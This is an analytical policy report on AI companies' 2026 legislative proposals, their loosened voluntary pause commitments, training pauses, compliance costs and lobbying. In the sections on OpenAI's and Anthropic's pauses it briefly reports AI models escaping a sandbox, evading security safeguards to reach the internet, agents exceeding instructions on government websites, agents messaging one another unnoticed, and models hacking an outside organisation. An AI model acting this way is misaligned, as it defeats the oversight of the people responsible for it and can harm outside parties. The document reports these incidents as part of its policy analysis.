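This fear has some basis in the FRONTIER Act. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore impose a shutdown similar to the June restrictions, which lasted 18 days, and lift it before any judge had looked at the evidence. The Secretary would have to inform Congress within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but neither safeguard would get the model back online. Mowshowitz's suggestion would help if the court challenge could begin within days. The government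 could still stop a dangerous model immediately, but an abusive order would not last long.

The draft would also give outside evaluators access to more companies. For example, a developer with $700 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending, whose models pass both compute thresholds, would meet the draft's revenue test, so an independent evaluator would check its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same developer would be too small to need a licensed evaluator and would need only a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, even if the framework is poor. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical, also thinks the draft is better on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

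Cimino's other defence was that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some of the company's ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that it was still working out whether and how to write them into law. Mowshowitz answered that people treat a circulated bill as a request and that it can become the starting point for negotiation. This is a problem for Anthropic's defence even if Cimino is sincere, because legislators who start from a weak text and then compromise will probably end up with a weaker one.

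Political constraints explain only part of the draft. Cimino said that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on regulation, which could explain why the draft included preemption. But three Republicans and three Democrats had already sponsored a bill that let the Secretary of Commerce act without going to court first, so Anthropic didn't need to offer a weaker power for Congress to consider its proposal. Anthropic's fear of the executive branch better explains why the draft's blocking power was weak.

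### Anthropic's replies

In his October reply, Cimino conceded most on preemption. He said the language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. The company wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he defended using courts but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the harm threshold came from California law and it was probably time to reconsider it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so criticism of the threshold applies to both bills.

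Amodei replied on 7 December, in the post on X that also covered SB 1047. He was responding to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. According to 凤凰网, Amodei said the document was an attempt to put the framework into legislative language at the request of some congressional offices. He said it was not a full bill, or even a first draft of one. He took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and making the preemption too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

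He also said he had not read it because it wasn't a serious effort to pass a bill. He said that if it had been, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, spent weeks talking to members of Congress, and probably published the text.

That makes it less likely that Amodei personally planned to ask for one thing in public and another in private. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's first response, in which a spokesperson called the document a bill and said Congress should act on its policies. The offices that received the document couldn't have known that Amodei hadn't read it. They had a text from Anthropic's federal affairs team, and staff could have copied its wording into a real bill.

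Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal law should mostly be a floor, which states could exceed. Anthropic's most recent known statutory text had been much closer to a ceiling. He may have changed his mind or corrected his staff's mistake, but he wrote the essay after the public criticism.

### What an essay leaves open

Amodei wrote in his June essay that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. That could mean an order that takes effect when a company receives it, or a petition that a judge may reject. Someone who had read only the essay would probably have expected Anthropic to draft something like the FRONTIER Act. The framework was a better guide because it mentioned the court petition, though only as one option. When a company offers a range of options, it is safest to assume that it could accept the lightest. Even a reader who assumed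 this would not have predicted the draft's preemption clause, which went beyond what Anthropic had said in the framework that it would accept.

The leak doesn't show what other companies ask for in private. OpenAI, Google and Meta also lobby Congress, and their disclosures don't include the wording they suggest. Readers who compare Anthropic's private draft with its rivals' public statements will penalise Anthropic because its document leaked. Even in that comparison, Anthropic's draft, though weak, went further on one point than OpenAI's public June blueprint, which gave nobody in government the power to stop a release.

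## Whether companies follow their own proposals before the law requires it

A company that wants Congress to require a safety practice can usually adopt the practice first. It doesn't need a statute to let in outside evaluators, publish its test results or hold back a model, and it can commit to these steps in its safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. All three have since loosened their commitments to stop, the ones that could cost them the most.

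### Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was enough for models at the time, but a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon would need the stricter ASL-3. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic scaled up faster than its safety procedures allowed.

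Anthropic's 2023 policy promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic repeated the promise but widened the exception. A footnote said that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own. The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It made the policy stricter in one way, by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

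The policy had its first real test in May 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the biological threshold, and applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In the same month, the House voted to suspend state AI rules for ten years. Legislation was becoming less likely, so it is hard to explain the safeguards as an attempt to prevent it.

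Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before first using it, so that the standard no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. A year later, the proposals published with Amodei's June essay called for every frontier developer to defend against threats from inside the company as well as outside.

### What the 2026 revision did

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant so far. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

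One of Anthropic's recommendations is that once AI can do the work of a large team of top researchers, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also dropped its general promise to stop training when safeguards fall behind.

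An appendix keeps a narrower promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It then waits until it can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
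- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It then waits until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

The current race doesn't look much like either situation. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. The other condition fails if even one competitor, in China or elsewhere, is careless. Most likely, a rival is close behind with weaker safeguards, in which case the policy does not require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic must explain publicly why it is going ahead. If its case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and a trust that appoints some of the directors must approve.

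Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explains this partly by the difficulty of testing whether a model is dangerous. The company had expected its capability thresholds to be clear, but its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It therefore cannot confidently claim that the models are safe, although passing the tests does not prove that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

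It also blamed politics, writing that the federal government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had said that the strictest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Anthropic dropped the promise openly, which was more honest than defining its higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. But it did so before reaching the levels at which keeping the promise would have been hardest. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

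People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic staff had created this impression "on more than a dozen occasions", in conversations specifically about whether the policy was binding.

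The employee is right about the 2024 footnote. The 2023 text is less helpful to Anthropic, because ordinary commercial competition is very different from a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitment broken, and that many now expect Anthropic to make some effort but not to do anything that would seriously interfere with its business plans.

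#### What Anthropic asks of others and does itself

The February revision also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to admit in it when its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as risky. The table compares Anthropic's June and November 2026 proposals for legislation with its own practice.

| | Proposed for every frontier developer | Anthropic's own practice |
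|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Every six months | Every three to six months |
| Outside review of the reports | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment | Under the February policy, required only when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information |
| Evaluators inside the company | Mandatory | Begun voluntarily |
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
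| Final decision on a dangerous model | An agency or court can overrule the company | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide |

The company did at least as much reporting as it later asked of others. Its own policy is weakest where its proposals would give an outsider power over it. This is partly unavoidable, because even a company that invites evaluators in can't easily create an authority that it has no power to dismiss.

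### OpenAI and Google DeepMind add conditions about rivals

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated each model's risks from low to critical, before and after safeguards, and stated that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a rule that, before deployment, a model with high capabilities must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The two rules are similar in strength, since both allow a dangerous model to be deployed once its safeguards are good enough.

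The main change was a clause about competitors, which said OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

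These conditions make the clause stricter than it sounds out of context, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The standard also depends on how protective a rival's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could relax its own to 60% and still be more protective. It could argue that attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model. If the rival later improved its safeguards beyond 60%, OpenAI's model would be easier to misuse until OpenAI tightened its own again.

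Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company wrote that if a model neared a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development" or use additional protocols such as more precise tests. Under the February 2025 version, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do society little good unless every company uses them.

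Other parts of Google DeepMind's framework became firmer. Under the 2025 version, the company can deploy a model that has reached a dangerous level only after an internal governance body approves the safety argument for it. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses, which its 2024 framework had not covered.

| Commitment | Earlier wording | Later wording | Change | Reason given |
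|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stop when safeguards lag | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (2023) | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (2026) | Much looser | Unclear thresholds, politics, and safeguards one company can't achieve alone |
| OpenAI: deploy only with adequate safeguards | "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" (2023) | "we may adjust our requirements" (2025) | Looser if a rival is careless | A rival's release can change the overall risk |
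| Google DeepMind: stop when safeguards lag | "would put on hold" (2024) | "may involve putting [...] on hold" (2025) | Looser | Some safeguards work only if all companies adopt them |

Meta's framework compared its models with other companies' from the start. In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, but it defined that risk as one the model would "uniquely enable". If a rival's model could already help with the same attack, Meta's arguably wouldn't uniquely enable it. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework and published one in August.

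All these companies argued, in some form, that restraint does little good if rivals don't share it. A company that believes this should want a law that binds its rivals too. OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025, a month after asking the White House to displace state rules on frontier model security and 23 days before Altman told the Senate that heavy-handed prior approval would be disastrous. Google made its revision a month before it also asked for preemption. Both companies cited the lack of a common standard while asking the government to remove state rules, which were the closest thing to one. Anthropic's position is more consistent, since it campaigned for a federal transparency law in 2025 and later for binding tests, though the draft bill it circulated in September 2026 was weak.

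### The Charter and the weapons pledge

OpenAI's 2026 principles also omit its 2018 Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. In 2025, Altman was predicting that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, and Anthropic, founded to work on safety, was by then a close competitor, yet OpenAI never announced that it was invoking the clause. The clause let OpenAI decide whether a rival qualified, so outsiders could not show that OpenAI had broken it.

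In its clause, OpenAI promised to yield if it was behind. Anthropic makes nearly the opposite promise in its new appendix, which is to wait if it is ahead. Anthropic's promise is easier to keep, since a company with a comfortable lead can slow down and still win, but it applies in fewer situations.

Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was easier to check because it named a type of product. Google removed it on 4 February 2025, along with its pledge on surveillance that violates international norms. To explain the new principles, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with a promise of human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This standard is looser because international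 law permits many weapons. Google DeepMind published its looser safety framework on the same day.

### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, is the most systematic check on voluntary promises. It covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. The researchers turned each commitment into a detailed list of criteria, searched for public evidence that companies had met them, and gave each of the 16 signatories a percentage score.

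OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

Wang and colleagues could count only what companies disclosed, so the eleven zeros don't show that those companies left their models unguarded. A company has reasonable grounds not to publish how it protects its most valuable files, but it could still let an outside auditor confirm that the protection exists, and the researchers recommended disclosures that others can verify. The method also favors companies that write a lot about themselves. OpenAI ranked highest for keeping its promises but opposed SB 1047 in the same period, so little can be inferred from its score about how it treats proposed laws.

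A percentage can also fail to show that a company acted late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. A scorer checking in May would have found the report, even though it wasn't available to people who used the model in its first weeks.

### OpenAI stops training

The companies' conduct in 2026 is better evidence than their texts because some of it was expensive. It also had some precedent. Amodei says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic* that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. Anthropic did not yet have a scaling policy that could have required the delay.

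OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. On 25 September OpenAI announced another pause, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026), the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the September pause to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

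OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. The pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October the company announced that training had restarted, with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

This was more than OpenAI had asked Congress to require. Its June blueprint proposed that assessors periodically examine internal models, but it gave nobody the power to stop training. The White House wasn't threatening to stop it either. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But members of Congress were pressing the companies to slow down, and OpenAI may have hoped to calm them.

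The pause also came after OpenAI's models had misbehaved, whereas a safety framework is meant to make a company stop beforehand. OpenAI alone decided which safeguards would be enough to restart.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments,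 but he hopes to "formalize" them over time.

Amodei thinks six weeks is a lot, given how close together the leading companies are. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks may therefore be worth more than it was a year ago, since six weeks of lost progress at that speed would equal 12 weeks at the old rate. But Anthropic did not lose all its progress, because it could keep improving its existing models.

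A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, raised a better objection, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway, so it would give up little by pausing. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could also settle the question, if they are allowed to see the training schedule and publish what they find. The transfer of staff is harder to fake, because the company can't use the same researchers for both jobs.

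ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but this rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish a company for any delay.

#### Fourteen days against sixty to ninety

Anthropic now waits two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, though Parekh notes that safety and security teams can use it immediately. Amodei's proposed law would begin with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

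The difference matters because people have been slow to notice when AI agents misbehave. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May 2026, and the company noticed at least a month later, on 4 July. Anthropic's models first hacked an outside organisation in April, but Anthropic started the search that uncovered it at least 82 days later, only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Two weeks would have been too short in both cases, and even 60 days would have been too short in Anthropic's. However, nobody was looking for these problems at the time, and a team that spends 14 days deliberately trying to make a model misbehave might learn more than a company that does little during a 90-day wait.

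A company isn't necessarily hypocritical if it adopts a shorter wait than it proposes for all companies. If a rival is three months behind, a company that waits alone for 90 days could lose most of its advantage in AI-assisted research, while a wait that binds everyone leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. Still, Anthropic chose the length of its own wait, decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and can end the experiment when it likes.

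### Holding back alone

Companies often argue that none of them can hold back alone. The events of 2026 suggest that this depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI stopped for about four weeks and remained one of the leading companies, though it said the pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic judged that it could tolerate a six-week pause. Neither case shows that a company could stop for six months and stay competitive, and the original Responsible Scaling Policy set no limit on how long a pause could last. If the next level had required security that RAND considered impossible, Anthropic might have had to stop indefinitely while its rivals continued. The argument is therefore a weak defence of never pausing, but a much stronger reason not to promise an open-ended pause.

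Companies also have options between acting alone and waiting for Congress. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four schemes for developers whose models turn out to have dangerous capabilities. Each developer could pause voluntarily under public pressure, developers could agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, they could hire a shared auditor and all pause if any model failed, or the law could require them to pause. The pauses of 2026 were closest to the voluntary scheme, though the companies paused because of incidents and a wish for better safeguards, not because a model had failed a test. An agreement or a shared auditor would address companies' fear of being overtaken by other participants, though antitrust law might be an obstacle.

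Critics instead conclude from the revisions that if companies rewrite their promises when they become inconvenient, a law without enforcement would be worth little. The comparison is slightly off, because a company can't amend a statute, even one that nobody enforces. But it fits a law that holds companies to rules they can rewrite themselves. Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been in a framework covered by SB 53, the company could have legally removed it by doing roughly what it did in February.

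Such a law may even encourage companies to promise less, since a state can fine them for breaking their promises. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive. Anthropic meets its legal obligations partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which lets it keep more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without necessarily making them enforceable.

Publication still has some value. Outsiders know the pledges were weakened because the companies published both versions, and criticism of the February revision may have made it harder for Anthropic to do nothing in November. But a disclosure law can't prevent a company from dropping a stopping rule it wrote itself. Keeping such a rule in place requires a legislature or regulator to set the condition. New York's legislature did this in the first version of the RAISE Act, which banned risky releases, but a rewrite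 that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed removed the ban.

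## Who would gain from the proposed rules, and what companies spend to shape them

A law that applies to every frontier company can still help some more than others. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs of a safety rule for models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations much more easily than small ones could, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is the version of the charge of regulatory capture in which rules burden rivals. Whether it holds depends on which developers the rules would cover and how much they would pay to comply.

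### Which developers the thresholds would cover

A compute threshold is also a rough price threshold. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $140 million. Newer chips would lower both costs.

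A well-funded start-up can afford $14 million. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, has identified 33 trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. They came from 12 developers, including Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the oil company Aramco. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Sacks would have a strong case if Anthropic's framework used compute alone.

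But the framework would cover a developer only if it also exceeds $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A start-up below both thresholds would have no obligations, however large its model. Anthropic's draft bill had a similar revenue test.

Sacks said in October that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That looks exaggerated but partly right. A software company that sold $600 million of AI features a year and trained its own model for $14 million would meet both tests despite being far from the frontier. It would, however, be an established company rather than the kind of start-up people usually worry about.

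All four plans in the table would cover the leading companies, including the one that proposed the plan. They differ more in how they would treat everyone else. The FRONTIER Act is a bill from members of Congress, but its detailed tiers make it a useful comparison.

| | Start-ups | Makers of open-weight models | Who pays for outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Exempt until they reach the revenue or spending cut-off | Same rules as closed developers | The developer, possibly through a common industry fund |
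| OpenAI's blueprint | Should face no "unnecessary barriers"; no figure given | No separate rule | Developers pay for audits; the government funds CAISI |
| Hassabis's standards body | Exempt unless a model passes the benchmark thresholds | Same rules as closed developers | Mostly the industry |
| FRONTIER Act | Model reports and incident reports if a model exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same rules, but releasing weights can require a new report | The developer |

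OpenAI wrote that a framework should not lock "today's industry structure into law", but its blueprint gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold, so readers can't check whether its proposal would do this. Khan similarly complains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI specified preemption "far more fully" than its thresholds.

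Hassabis's plan would require a company of any size to submit its model if the model scored well enough, even a ten-person company with an unusually good training method. This makes sense for safety, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. It also means that small developers would be exempt only until their models reached that score.

### What compliance would cost

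Outside evaluation of frontier models is too new to have reliable prices, so the estimate below uses invented ones. It compares a large developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI with a small one that spends $200 million. Both have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One such training run would use most of the small developer's yearly budget, so that developer is close to the smallest company the FRONTIER Act could cover.

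The Act places more duties on larger developers, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. Every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain a licensed evaluator.

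The estimate assumes that a compliance employee costs $500,000 a year and that the large developer needs 20 of them, half for reports and half for its framework. The small developer has fewer models and needs fewer people. The evaluator's line includes computing power and engineers' time spent helping with the tests.

| Yearly cost | Large developer | Small developer under the Act | Small developer if every duty applied |
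|---|---|---|---|
| Model and incident reports | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Safety framework | $5 million | None | $3 million |
| Compliance audit | $2 million | None | $1 million |
| Outside evaluator | $28 million | None | $10 million |
| Total | $40 million | $2 million | $16 million |
| Share of AI budget | 0.4% | 1% | 8% |

If all costs tripled, the shares would be 1.2%, 3% and 24%. The small developer pays a larger share in every version, but the tiers remove most of the difference. Without them, its share would be twenty times the large developer's, which is the situation Sacks describes.

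The companies with the most to lose are probably those just above a cut-off. Suppose a developer earns and spends $600 million a year on AI. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have to meet the full set of duties. If these cost $25 million, they would take up about 4% of its budget, ten times the large developer's share. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need an audit but not a licensed evaluator. Anthropic's cut-off is therefore harder on mid-sized competitors than the Act's. But it is much easier on them than the $100 million revenue cut-off Anthropic suggested in 2025 would have been with the same duties.

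The cost of a delay, by contrast, depends on the revenue lost. Suppose a new model brings in revenue at a yearly rate equal to half its developer's AI budget. Holding it back for 30 days would cost about 4% of that budget, whether the developer is large or small. For the large developer, that is around $410 million, ten times the direct cost of compliance. A start-up running out of cash might not survive the wait, but in general a pre-release review costs the most for the companies that earn the most. This may explain why companies argue much more about deadlines than about the price of an audit.

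Hassabis's plan adds a fee, but he did not say how the body would divide it among its members. Suppose the body costs $100 million a year, about what a draft House bill implied for CAISI, and its six members are five large developers and the small one. With equal shares, each would owe $16.7 million, which is 0.2% of a large developer's budget and 8% of the small one's. With shares proportional to AI spending, the small developer would owe $400,000. The fee formula could matter as much to a newcomer as the threshold.

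Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires. An exemption wouldn't remove this advantage entirely. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, and a bank choosing between two chatbots may prefer the certified one even if the law doesn't require the other to be certified.

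### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei argued, correctly, that once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. A good free model also takes customers from companies that sell access to closed ones, and Sacks suggested that the scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture.

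Commercial interest matters more on the question of open-weight models than in most of the debate. If regulation made closed models more expensive, customers could switch to free open-weight ones. A company hoping to profit from the rules would therefore want them to cover open-weight models, as would a company that feared misuse.

The headline overstates how close the two companies were. OpenAI has released open-weight models, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances in such models "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted open models to exist within a national framework, but had not explained how that would work. Its more specific complaint was about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

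The safety argument is weakest for distillation, though copying a model can spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards. The Trump administration's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, described Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, a complaint about lost business that applies equally to a harmless model. Supporters of open models feared that officials would restrict models that developers had built independently. Anthropic's June framework would also set up channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other.

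Researchers also have a stake in the rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

Even identical rules would affect closed and open-weight developers differently. A closed developer whose model can provide dangerous information about pathogens can add a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, and then pass a test of the whole system. An open-weight developer can't rely on a classifier, because users can remove it. It has to make the model itself safe, which may mean giving up some useful abilities. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has a smaller asymmetry, because it lists releasing model weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification". A company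 that first sold access to a model and later published its weights might therefore have to write a second report.

These differences reflect a real difference in risk, so they don't prove bad faith. A company worried about misuse should accept anyone releasing an open-weight model that has passed the same tests for dangerous abilities, even a Chinese model that undercuts its prices. If the company still wants restrictions, it is probably protecting its sales. As of July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed a rule detailed enough to show whether it would restrict such models.

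OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to shutting out competitors, since it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A foreign developer might never apply for one. But CAISI could download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help, so the rule would shut out competitors only if CAISI chose not to test their models.

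### Rules that would bind the proposer

Anthropic's training figures are the best evidence against the capture charge. Sacks said leading frontier models were trained with about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times Anthropic's proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This count includes the later stages of training, as the forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's threshold also includes those stages, so the two figures are comparable.

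Anthropic knew these numbers when it chose a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, and its competitors did not. If it had wanted to burden others and spare itself, 10<sup>26</sup> would have been the obvious choice, because most of its own models would have escaped the rules for individual models, while developers who use more computing power for the same result would have had to comply. The lower threshold covers more small models but also more of Anthropic's own. The higher one wouldn't have exempted the company altogether, since a single model above 10<sup>26</sup> would still make it a frontier developer under the Act.

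Anthropic's framework also doesn't protect the company from state lawsuits, though Anthropic could easily have requested that protection. In November, it proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help with research, a rule that would most hold back whichever company has the best model.

Some of the proposed rules would require little new work from Anthropic, which already published risk reports as often as its framework would require. A shared waiting period would also preserve the leading companies' advantage, which would benefit Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

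The claim that the 2026 proposals would crush start-ups is weak where they include revenue or spending tests. Representative Scott Franklin said the FRONTIER Act focuses "only on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Capitol Releases.

The charge is stronger for mid-sized companies just above a cut-off and for makers of open-weight models, who compete most directly with the companies proposing the rules.

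### Lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun to lobby Washington when Altman and Amodei testified in 2023. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying that year and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Meta reported about $19 million and $24 million for the same two years, and Google and Microsoft each spent around $10 million a year or more.

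Anthropic then grew fastest. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The five companies reported these totals for April to June 2026:

| | Spending | Some of the topics disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
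| Google | $3.57 million | AI safety standards |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | AI safety standards |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

OpenAI spent more than in any previous quarter, but Meta spent five times as much. Some of the topics Meta lobbied on, such as online child safety, have little to do with the rules proposed for frontier models. The June export directive forced Anthropic to negotiate with the Commerce Department over its own products that quarter, so part of its increase in spending paid for defending them.

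### Super PACs and donations

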